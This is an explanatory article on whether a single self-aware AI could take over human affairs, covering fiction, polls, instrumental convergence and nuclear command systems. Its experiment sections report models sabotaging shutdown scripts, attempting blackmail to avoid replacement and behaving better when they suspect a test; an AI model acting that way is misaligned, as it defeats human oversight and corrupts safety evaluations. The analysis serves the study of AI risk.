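# The Terminator scenario: could a single self-aware AI take over human affairs and make people redundant?

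## What the scenario claims

The Terminator scenario is the popular name for the fear that a single artificial intelligence (AI) will become self-aware, turn on the people who built it, seize weapons, power stations, transport and factories, and leave humans with no role. The name comes from the 1984 film *The Terminator*, whose villain is a military computer network called Skynet. Specialists rarely use the phrase, preferring "loss of control" or "AI takeover", and they disagree widely about both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

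The scenario combines at least six claims, and any of them can be true while others are false.

1. There is one system. A world in which forty rival AIs had pushed humans aside would be bad news for humans, but it would not be this scenario.
2. It is self-aware. That could mean that it has feelings, or only that it has accurate information about its own situation.
3. It is hostile. Harm can also come from a machine that is indifferent to people, or that pursues a badly chosen goal.
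4. It acts suddenly, before anyone can organise a response.
5. It controls weapons, infrastructure, transport and production. These are four different engineering problems, and a hold on one does not bring the others with it.
6. Humans become redundant. This does not follow from the fifth claim: an occupying army controls a country and still needs its farmers.

That makes sixty-four possible combinations, but researchers tend to discuss only a few. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts these risks along seven dimensions, one of which is whether the harm comes from a single agent or from the interaction of many. Chin classes sudden loss of control as a single-agent risk, in which a superintelligent AI leads directly to disaster, and gradual loss of control as a many-agent risk with many feedback loops. These pairings are natural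 but not necessary, since a single system could also accumulate influence over twenty years. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, find a similar spread among experts who expect humanity to lose control of very advanced AI. Some picture one system that cooperates at first and then turns against people, while others picture people gradually handing over economic, political and social functions.

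The six claims can be tested by comparing fiction and theory with things people have built or suffered. The fiction and theory are the *Terminator* films, Nick Bostrom's argument for a "singleton" (a world order with one decision-maker at the top that no rival can displace), two detailed takeover stories from 2025, and the rival account of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step without any seizure of power. The real cases are the machinery of weapons, power grids and transport, attempts to run an economy from one computer network, and the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Each case challenges only some of the claims.

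### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, but they are not superintelligences because they cannot draft a lease or settle a quarrel between neighbours. An AI with the same advantage over people in law, chemistry, persuasion and military planning, as well as chess, would be one. Amadori and colleagues note that some experts reserve the term for an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

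In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals come to decide what happens, and humans can no longer stop them. Superintelligence is one route to this, though perhaps not the only one. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated. This argument relies on there being many AIs, so whether it describes a takeover by a single AI depends on what counts as one system.

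An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give the example of an agent planning a poetry reading. It has to pick a venue, decide whom to invite and work around clashing schedules, ideally without its user thinking about any of this. A chatbot that only answers a question about poetry is not acting as an agent in this sense.

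People mean two things by "self-aware". One is consciousness, which is having subjective experience, such as feeling pain. The other is situational awareness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as an AI system's ability to access and use information about itself, about the processes that can modify it, or about the setting in which it runs. An observer can test for situational awareness by watching behaviour, and the report notes that its definition assumes nothing about whether AI systems are conscious. In the report's example, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them complete, and the model's written reasoning included a guess that the exercise might be a test.

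The philosopher Goldstein distinguishes a unipolar outcome, in which a single superintelligence shapes the future, from a multipolar outcome, in which several do so by cooperating or fighting. More broadly, a future is multipolar if many AI systems or groups hold power and none dominates. People might not be in charge in a multipolar future, since machines might hold all the power.

### Hostile and sudden

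Researchers now mostly ask whether an AI system is "misaligned" rather than "hostile". A misaligned system tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent went wrong without malice, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Chin similarly argues that a single AI could cause a catastrophe without intending to, if it is competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in one. The hostility can also be entirely human, as when somebody instructs an AI to undermine other people's control.

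The claim that AI would take over suddenly is also ambiguous. It could mean that the machines' abilities would grow quickly, that people would hand work to them quickly, or only that the final loss of control would be quick. On 6 May 2010 the leading US stock indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, wiping out almost $1 trillion of market value before they recovered. Chin uses this "flash crash" as a precedent for gradual loss of control. It fits that description because the shift to high-speed automated trading that made the crash possible took years, even though the collapse itself took minutes.

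### One system, many copies

AIs are harder to count than people, who each have one body. An AI model is physically a large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", set during training. A company can copy that file onto as many servers as it can pay for, and each server runs the same numbers on different inputs. One named model can therefore serve thousands of people in the same second.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes between a model, a system and an instance. The model is the set of parameters. The system is the model together with the software that runs it and provides its functions to users. An instance is, roughly, one run of the system with its own history of inputs. Two people who open ChatGPT use the same system but separate instances, so what one types does not appear in the other's conversation unless other software transfers it. Instances also lack sharp boundaries.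 A user who regenerates a reply splits one conversation into two branches, and two instances can merge into a new system.

Arbel and colleagues show where this leads with a story set in 2030. A man taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up his home internet. The AI agent behind the app makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out a cluster of cheap open-source agents to probe his router and nearby access points. His home assistant coordinates with them all. Three months later the FBI comes to his door, because his network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. It is unclear how many AI actors were responsible. The original agent and its copies could count as one, since they began identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

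At least three ways of counting are available, and "one system" means something different under each.

The first way to count AIs is by program, so that all copies with the same weights are one AI. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends something close to this, because the character a model displays persists across its conversations. On that view, a single "helpful assistant" mind can be present in every server that runs the model. The paper compares this to the case of a captive, Chanda, whose captors run several instances of him in parallel to get more computer code out of him. All of the instances are still Chanda. The main objection is that the instances have no psychological connection with one another and can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. Copies that disagreed about the facts and had no way to settle the disagreement would have serious trouble coordinating a takeover.

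Counting goals gives a different answer. Arbel and colleagues favour this method for legal purposes and explain it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't change Betty's conduct, so the law has to treat them as two people. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one, or they will pass the blame and the money back and forth. Similarly, if all copies of a model share a single goal, closing one conversation barely sets that goal back, because the other copies carry on. If each conversation has its own task and aim, closing it ends the pursuit of that aim.

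Finally, one can count chains of command. An army is one organisation, although its soldiers want different things, because orders come from the top. AI agents already work like this on a small scale. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model that, according to its developer, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. They also propose a new kind of company in which an AI manager would give subordinate AIs narrow permissions. The subordinates might not share the manager's goals, but they would have less power over what the company did.

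These counts often differ in ordinary business. Two firms' purchasing agents may run on the same model and negotiate with each other, so one program serves two goals and two chains of command. One manager agent may direct helpers from three different developers. In the strict form of the single-system scenario, one AI, acting as one agent, comes to control human affairs as a whole. Copies with identical weights would not count as one agent unless they also shared a goal or reliably obeyed something that coordinated them.

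### Disabling, commanding, running

"Control" can mean AI's control over people or people's control over AI. Policy documents that discuss loss of control mean the second. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more narrowly, as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares such definitions and finds no common one. They differ, among other things, on whether the loss has to be permanent.

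All of these are about what people can no longer do to the machine. A program that copies itself from server to server, and that nobody manages to delete, is out of control in this sense, but it may not control anything important itself. The Terminator scenario also requires the machine to control things in the world, and "control" can then mean three very different achievements.

Disabling a system means stopping it from working. Chin recounts that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial control equipment, reportedly damaged 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant so badly that the plant retired them. The sabotage was remarkable, but it did not enable anyone to enrich uranium.

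Commanding a system means getting it to do what one wants while its equipment and staff keep working, as a hijacker does with an airliner. On a larger scale, Chin offers the Chilean coup of 1973 as the nearest human parallel to a sudden AI takeover, in which the military quickly took over an established state and seventeen years of dictatorship followed. The officers had people to carry out their orders, whereas an AI would have to find such people or replace them.

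Running a system well for years is even harder than seizing it. A hijacker can hold a plane until the fuel runs out, but an airline needs mechanics, spare parts, crew rosters, fuel contracts and someone to handle weather disruptions. The work is constant, and much of it is dull and physical.

An AI's reach depends a good deal on what people have connected it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three relevant features of an AI's surroundings: how critical a process it is used in, what channels it has to affect the world, and what it has permission to do, such as executing code or moving money. A customer-service chatbot has little of any of these. An AI with access to cloud computing could set up new computing resources, perhaps for copies of itself. Such access and permissions can be enough to disable systems, and sometimes to command them, but running a power grid through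 a winter also takes crews with trucks, or machines that can do their work.

### Three ways to be redundant

To most people, "redundant" means out of a job. Economists disagree about how far AI will take this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some predict modest effects on total employment, while others argue that wages and employment would fall a long way if AI came to outperform people at nearly all tasks. The report's estimate that AI could affect around 60% of jobs in advanced economies doesn't settle this, because it includes both jobs that AI might assist and jobs it might replace. Even near-complete unemployment need not end people's part in the economy. A landlord who lives on rents already takes part without a job, and Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought in which humans could give up almost all productive work and remain as owners of capital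 and consumers.

People would be redundant in a second, political sense if nobody with power needed to take account of what they want. People usually have leverage because they can withhold something, such as work, taxes or obedience. A job is neither necessary nor sufficient for this leverage. Pensioners have no jobs, but governments still worry about their votes, while forced labourers work all day and have no say.

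People would also be redundant in another sense if the machines could keep going without them. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls AI self-sufficient when it has the factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing its own population without human mental or physical labor. Her test is whether the machines would repair what breaks and carry on if a plague killed everyone.

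This last meaning is by far the most demanding, and it matters to the claim that AI would be hostile. AIs that made every important decision could still depend on miners and electricians, and if they killed those people too early, they would lose the power stations and chip plants they need. Self-sufficient AIs would lose that reason to spare people, but self-sufficiency alone wouldn't give them a reason to attack; people leave most city pigeons alive despite having no use for them.

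## Skynet, and whether self-awareness matters

In *The Terminator* (1984), a few lines of dialogue give Skynet's history. Kyle Reese, a soldier who has travelled back from 2029, explains that the US military connected a new network of defence computers to everything and trusted it to run it all. The network "got smart", saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The nuclear war that followed killed most of humanity, and the machines used some of the survivors as slave labour.

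*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) describes how Skynet takes control. A company called Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of computers to the US military. Its computers fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews, and Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet. On 4 August 1997 Skynet goes online and replaces human decisions in strategic defence, a step that no nuclear state is publicly known to have taken in full. It learns rapidly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then launches nuclear missiles at Russia because it knows that Russia will retaliate against the United States.

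Even within the story, self-awareness isn't obviously the dangerous step. The operators gave Skynet control of the missiles 25 days before it became self-aware. If it had become self-aware while running a payroll department, they could probably have shut it down. A Skynet that never became self-aware could have started the same war by mistaking a flock of geese for incoming bombers.

The two films also suggest different motives. In Reese's account, Skynet judges people to be a threat and tries to exterminate them, while in the 1991 film it attacks after people try to switch it off. The second motive is much closer to what researchers worry about. Neither film explains how Skynet keeps its power stations and factories going after a nuclear war, though the slave labourers are part of an answer. Skynet attacks too early by Cotra's test of whether machines could carry on without people.

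D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) starts with the same handover. The president of a future North American state gives a computer irreversible control of its nuclear weapons, believing that an unemotional machine will make the world safer. Colossus detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and the two governments agree to link them. When the machines begin trading scientific theories too fast for anyone to monitor, the leaders cut the link. Each computer fires a missile at the other's country, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the humans restore the connection. The leaders give in, but the explosions still kill thousands.

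From then on Colossus rules by threat. It watches its designer, Charles Forbin, through cameras and microphones, and it fires a missile at Los Angeles to punish sabotage. It claims to be improving humanity and assures Forbin that people will come to respect and even love it. Skynet destroys human society, but Colossus wants people alive and working under its command, and it orders Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight. The novel also arrives at rule by a single machine in a way the two films don't, starting with two rival machines that find they have more in common with each other than with their owners.

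### What the public believes

Surveys disagree about how many people fear something like this, and much of the disagreement comes from the wording. The most detailed British evidence predates ChatGPT. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel chosen to represent the UK, and showed those who had heard of AI eight statements about its future. The nearest to the Terminator scenario was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." Of the respondents, 44% had heard this idea, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited. 30% thought it likely to come true, and 16% thought it unlikely. Slightly more people, 51%, were concerned about a statement that described people becoming over-reliant on machines, which would replace them in jobs and relationships. The statement about powerful computers doesn't mention hostility, so people who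 found it likely may not have been thinking of killer robots.

American pollsters have asked more directly about extinction. In an early poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In June 2025, the figure was 43% among 1,112 adult citizens, up from 37% that March (YouGov, 2025). The margin of error was about four points, so some of that rise could be noise. Two months later, YouGov asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Only 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids also ranked higher. People can say they are "somewhat concerned" about any number of dangers, but a limit of three picks makes them weigh each danger against the others.

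A similar gap appears in a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but just 6% put AI among their top two issues. People may not really believe what they tell the pollster, or they may believe it but think voting can't help.

Polls from September 2026, taken after a burst of news about rogue AI agents and warnings from AI company staff, have higher numbers. Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico on 13–15 September, which led to headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives a less dramatic breakdown: 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the "moderate" group, the total is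 37%. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That wording covers even a potential threat, so it would be wrong to read the two polls as a ten-point rise in two weeks.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those asked, 52% said humans and 33% said AI agents. This is the most useful result for the Terminator scenario because it separates fear of AI turning on people from fear of people misusing it. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. None of these questions covered whether a single system would do it, or whether it would have to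 be self-aware.

General unease about AI is steadier than the extinction numbers. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier.

There is little evidence on whether films cause the fear. In the British survey, only 14 respondents mentioned fiction in their answers to the open questions, and only two of them named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues consider that too few to draw conclusions from. The answers are weak evidence either way, because people often can't say where they got an idea. The survey found that 48% of men and 39% of women had heard the idea of computers becoming more powerful than people. The researchers suggest that the gap might exist because science fiction has long targeted young men. They were surprised that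 people of lower socioeconomic status were less likely to have heard the idea, given how often tabloids illustrate AI stories with a Terminator robot.

Films are a poor explanation for recent changes in how many people worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals with this concern has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%, though both groups grew up with the same films. Skynet may still be what people picture when they hear "AI takeover", but testing that would take something as direct as an experiment in which some people watch the film and others don't.

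### Instrumental convergence

The main argument that AI could resist people without being conscious is called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It says that very different goals give reasons for the same means. One way to lay it out is:

1. The system has a goal, in the sense that it chooses actions by how well they would bring about some outcome.
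2. For most outcomes, some means help almost regardless of what the outcome is. They include staying in operation, keeping the same goal, and gaining money, computing power or information.
3. The system can work this out, and it has some of these means within reach.
4. Nothing else in its goal or training counts strongly enough against using them.
5. Therefore the system will tend to use them, whatever its goal is.

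Suppose a hospital has a program that transcribes old paper records overnight. The program scores 1 if it has transcribed the whole batch by 8 a.m. and 0 otherwise. It finishes on 95% of the nights when nobody interrupts it, but on one night in five a caretaker switches the machine off at midnight to save electricity. The program has access to the power settings and could disable the caretaker's switch. Doing so would take a few minutes, so it would then finish on 94% of nights rather than 95%.

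The program has a 76% chance of success (0.8 × 0.95) if it leaves the switch alone and a 94% chance if it disables the switch. A program that picks the action with the higher expected score will disable the switch. It does so without any fear of death or opinion about the caretaker. It would clear space on a full disk for the same reason, and once the batch is done, whether the machine stays on no longer affects its score.

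Giving the program full marks on any night when the caretaker switches it off would fix this problem but create another. Leaving the switch alone would then score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.96, which beats 0.94. But a certain shutdown would score 1, so the program would do best by getting itself switched off, perhaps by making an alarming noise at midnight. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues discuss this kind of difficulty in *Corrigibility* (2015). A more promising approach, from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), is to make the machine uncertain about what its user wants. An attempt to switch it off is then evidence that it was about to do something bad, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. That reason weakens if the machine becomes very sure of what the user wants, or if it believes the user makes a lot of mistakes.

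Some of the argument has mathematical support. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. But the theorems concern optimal strategies averaged over a huge range of goals. Real AI systems are not optimal, and developers don't choose the systems' goals at random.

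I think premises 1 and 4 are the weak points, or at least the ones engineers can do something about. A chatbot may not pursue any outcome beyond the current reply, and training may teach a system that obeying a stop order matters more than finishing its task. The conclusion is also fairly modest. The hospital program has a reason to disable one switch, but it would need a much larger goal and much greater abilities to have a reason to seize the hospital.

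None of the five steps mentions experience. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses a thought experiment in *Human Compatible* (2019) to argue that competence matters, not consciousness. Suppose you have analysed a program's code and found that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. If somebody then tells you that the code will also make the machine conscious, your prediction shouldn't change, because the code will run in the same way.

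But the other meaning of "self-aware", situational awareness, does matter. To disable the switch on purpose, the hospital program has to represent that the transcribing stops when its machine is off. This takes very little situational awareness, and a system that planned to deceive its developers would need far more. *Terminator 2* doesn't distinguish the two meanings when it has Skynet "become self-aware" at a particular minute.

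### The objection that intelligence brings no drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long rejected the Terminator scenario. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive because humans have both. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and gave some social species an urge to dominate one another. AI didn't evolve by competing to survive and reproduce, so it has no such instinct unless somebody builds it in.

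The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He defines intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, and argues that being clever doesn't make anyone want anything in particular. He adds that takeover stories depend on engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

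The first half of this is a good objection to Skynet, particularly the Skynet of 1984, which seems to conclude that people are a threat simply by getting smarter. It's much weaker against instrumental convergence, because Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, and the hospital program has no urge to dominate anybody. In a public Facebook debate in 2019, Russell told LeCun that if a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and it has a way to stop a person who might switch it off, its best strategy will include stopping them.

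LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to resist. He also argued that engineers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that if it misbehaved in a way they hadn't foreseen, they could add a new term to its objective. By this point the two sides agree about the toy example but disagree about how reliably engineers would fix it.

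I find LeCun's answers more convincing for machines whose objectives people write down than for today's language models. Developers train a language model on examples and rewards instead of writing out its goals, then run tests to find out what it learned. The agent that kept going to the coin's old spot picked up its wrong goal from this kind of training. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty by and about people who don't want to die. They could pick up something that works like a survival instinct by imitation, even though they never evolved. But they could also pick up obedience and decency from the same writing, and developers train for both.

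### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers have tested whether current models will interfere with being switched off. The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a non-profit. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models access to a computer and a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could allow the shutdown or tamper with the script that performed it.

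In the first results Palisade published, in May 2025, it had told the models to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the same test always complied. Later tests included newer models and many more versions of the prompt. The rate of sabotage varied a lot with the prompt's wording and with where the instruction appeared in it, and reached 97% in the worst case.

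Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been instructed both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which took priority. When the researchers added a line saying that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. In response, Palisade tested clearer instructions of its own and found that some models still resisted. It also found that resistance depended on whether the prompt mentioned the model's own survival, for example by warning that the model would never run again. If the models resisted only to finish the maths problems, that warning shouldn't make much difference.

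There is decent evidence that some models will sabotage a shutdown to finish a task, as the hospital example predicts, and weaker evidence of something more like self-preservation. A model that disables its off switch can't be stopped that way, even if it only misread its priorities. But all of this happened in a sandbox, over a handful of maths problems, and the models did it by editing a short script that the researchers had left accessible.

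*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies by having them handle email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models did so even when the replacement would pursue the same goal, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to achieve that goal.

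The researchers had closed off most of the gentler options and put the affair where the model would find it, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The models may have been completing a familiar kind of story. Alex Turner, who led the work on optimal policies, has suggested in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025) that writing about treacherous AI could teach models to behave treacherously. If he is right, the *Terminator* films may have influenced AI models more than anyone has shown they influenced the public. This explanation of the results is still a hypothesis, and an AI that copied Skynet would be dangerous whatever its reasons.

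### Experiments on situational awareness and introspection

In the blackmail study, Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail.

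Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each one was to be a test. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test above a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that has read thousands of exam questions doesn't need a rich sense of self to recognise another one.

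This ability makes safety tests harder to interpret. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. Some of the drop was probably real, but developers can't fully rely on the 0.4% figure to predict how the model behaves when nobody is checking.

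Introspection is harder to test, because a model can describe its inner states by repeating the kinds of things people say about theirs. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as "bread". Then he added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. He could check the answer because he knew which concept he had added.

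Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the right strength and in the right part of the network. It almost never reported an injected thought when there wasn't one. To check whether injections made the model answer "yes" to anything, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and the injections did not produce a similar rise in "yes" answers. This looks like a real but unreliable ability to report on some internal states.

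None of these experiments shows that a model is conscious. A phone that dims its screen when the battery is low has a little situational awareness, but nobody thinks it is conscious. Resisting shutdown is no better as evidence, because the hospital program would do it by comparing two numbers. Models' claims about their own experience are weak evidence too, because models learned to talk from people, who often describe their own experiences.

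Lindsey's result comes closest, because some theories hold that a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Other theories require something else, such as a body or a particular physical structure, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have found subjective experience. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators from several leading scientific theories and checked AI systems against it. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of that time, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

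## Weapons, power grids and transport

An AI, conscious or not, can affect the physical world only through equipment that somebody has connected to it or that it can break into. In the Terminator films, the US military gave Skynet control of its missiles. Real weapons, power grids and transport networks vary a lot in how much a computer could do with them without human help. In each case, disabling the system is a very different task from commanding or running it.

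### Nuclear command

The nearest real counterpart to Skynet is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand. Soviet planners in the 1970s worried that a surprise nuclear strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation, and Perimeter was meant to send the order even if that happened.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984 of a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles automatically. The General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sent a radio station in the Moscow military district a message that contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles and enabled the station to act on its own. In a real war, devices at the station would then check for nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. If they detected both, the station would assemble a launch order and send it through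 a buried antenna to special rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over the missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the missiles below would fire without any action by their crews. In the test, one missile in Kazakhstan received the order and flew to Kamchatka.

Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Insiders interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) disagreed about whether anyone in the chain could refuse to launch. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, said that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the launch without anyone pushing a button. He added that the system was off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis. Nine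 months later an engineer, Viktor Surikov, said that his team had designed this automatic trigger but that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, gave a version between these two. In his account, as reported in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, officials first had to switch the system on. It then monitored seismic, radiation and pressure sensors, and if they indicated an attack, it tried to reach the country's leaders. It moved towards retaliation only if that failed, and even then it wasn't fully automatic. In David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), three duty officers in a deep bunker make the final decision.

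The best evidence favours the accounts in which people were part of the system. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss an automatic mode, which the leadership could have activated in a "threatening period" while warning the enemy that it had done so. They also show that the idea lacked support among senior leaders and that the system never operated in this mode. How much freedom the officers in the bunker had is still unknown.

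A computer in charge of Perimeter's sensors would therefore have been far from controlling the Soviet arsenal. Podvig explains that in peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the political and military leaders issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a later order. People further down the chain of command could also refuse. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty rocket-force command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. One division obeyed, but the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

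The better-known case of people overruling a machine is the false alarm of 26 September 1983. The Soviet satellite warning system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, registered a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it registered several more and automatically passed the alarm to higher command. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found nothing wrong. But the picture from the satellites' sensors didn't confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false.

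He later explained that a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, that a real one would involve far more than a handful of missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable. According to Physics Today, ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. An official investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellites' signal in difficult lighting.

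Podvig considers the danger of nuclear war in the Petrov incident "somewhat exaggerated", although the US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* repeats the popular account that Petrov's decision prevented one. Higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false without him, and at that stage they could at most have sought the preliminary command. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching.

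In both accounts, it helped that people distrusted the computer. Podvig thinks the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems was a protection, because operators were used to treating odd signals as faults. That protection would weaken as the systems improved. An officer whose AI assistant has been right 10,000 times in a row has much less reason to doubt it the next time, and may have no simple way to check. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain its assessment is correct.

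Governments have mostly promised to keep people in charge of the final decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first joint statement of this position by the United States and China. It was a sentence in a summit statement, with no means of verification. The following month the US Congress adopted a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. But support for human control hasn't led to support for shared rules. When the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command in December 2025, the United States and Russia voted against it.

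Some strategists want more automation. An article on the website of Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, argues that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI to preserve deterrence when leaders have very little time to decide. The article concedes that readers will think of Skynet. Much the same reasoning led to Perimeter, but the Soviet leadership didn't adopt the automatic version, even though it had good reason to fear a surprise attack.

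A promise that a human will make the final decision to launch also doesn't prevent AI from influencing that decision. A president could personally authorise a launch after AI had selected the satellite images, estimated the odds of an attack and drafted the options. An AI trying to start a war might be more likely to succeed by misleading the people who make the decision than by trying to bypass them.

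### Autonomous weapons and the Anthropic dispute

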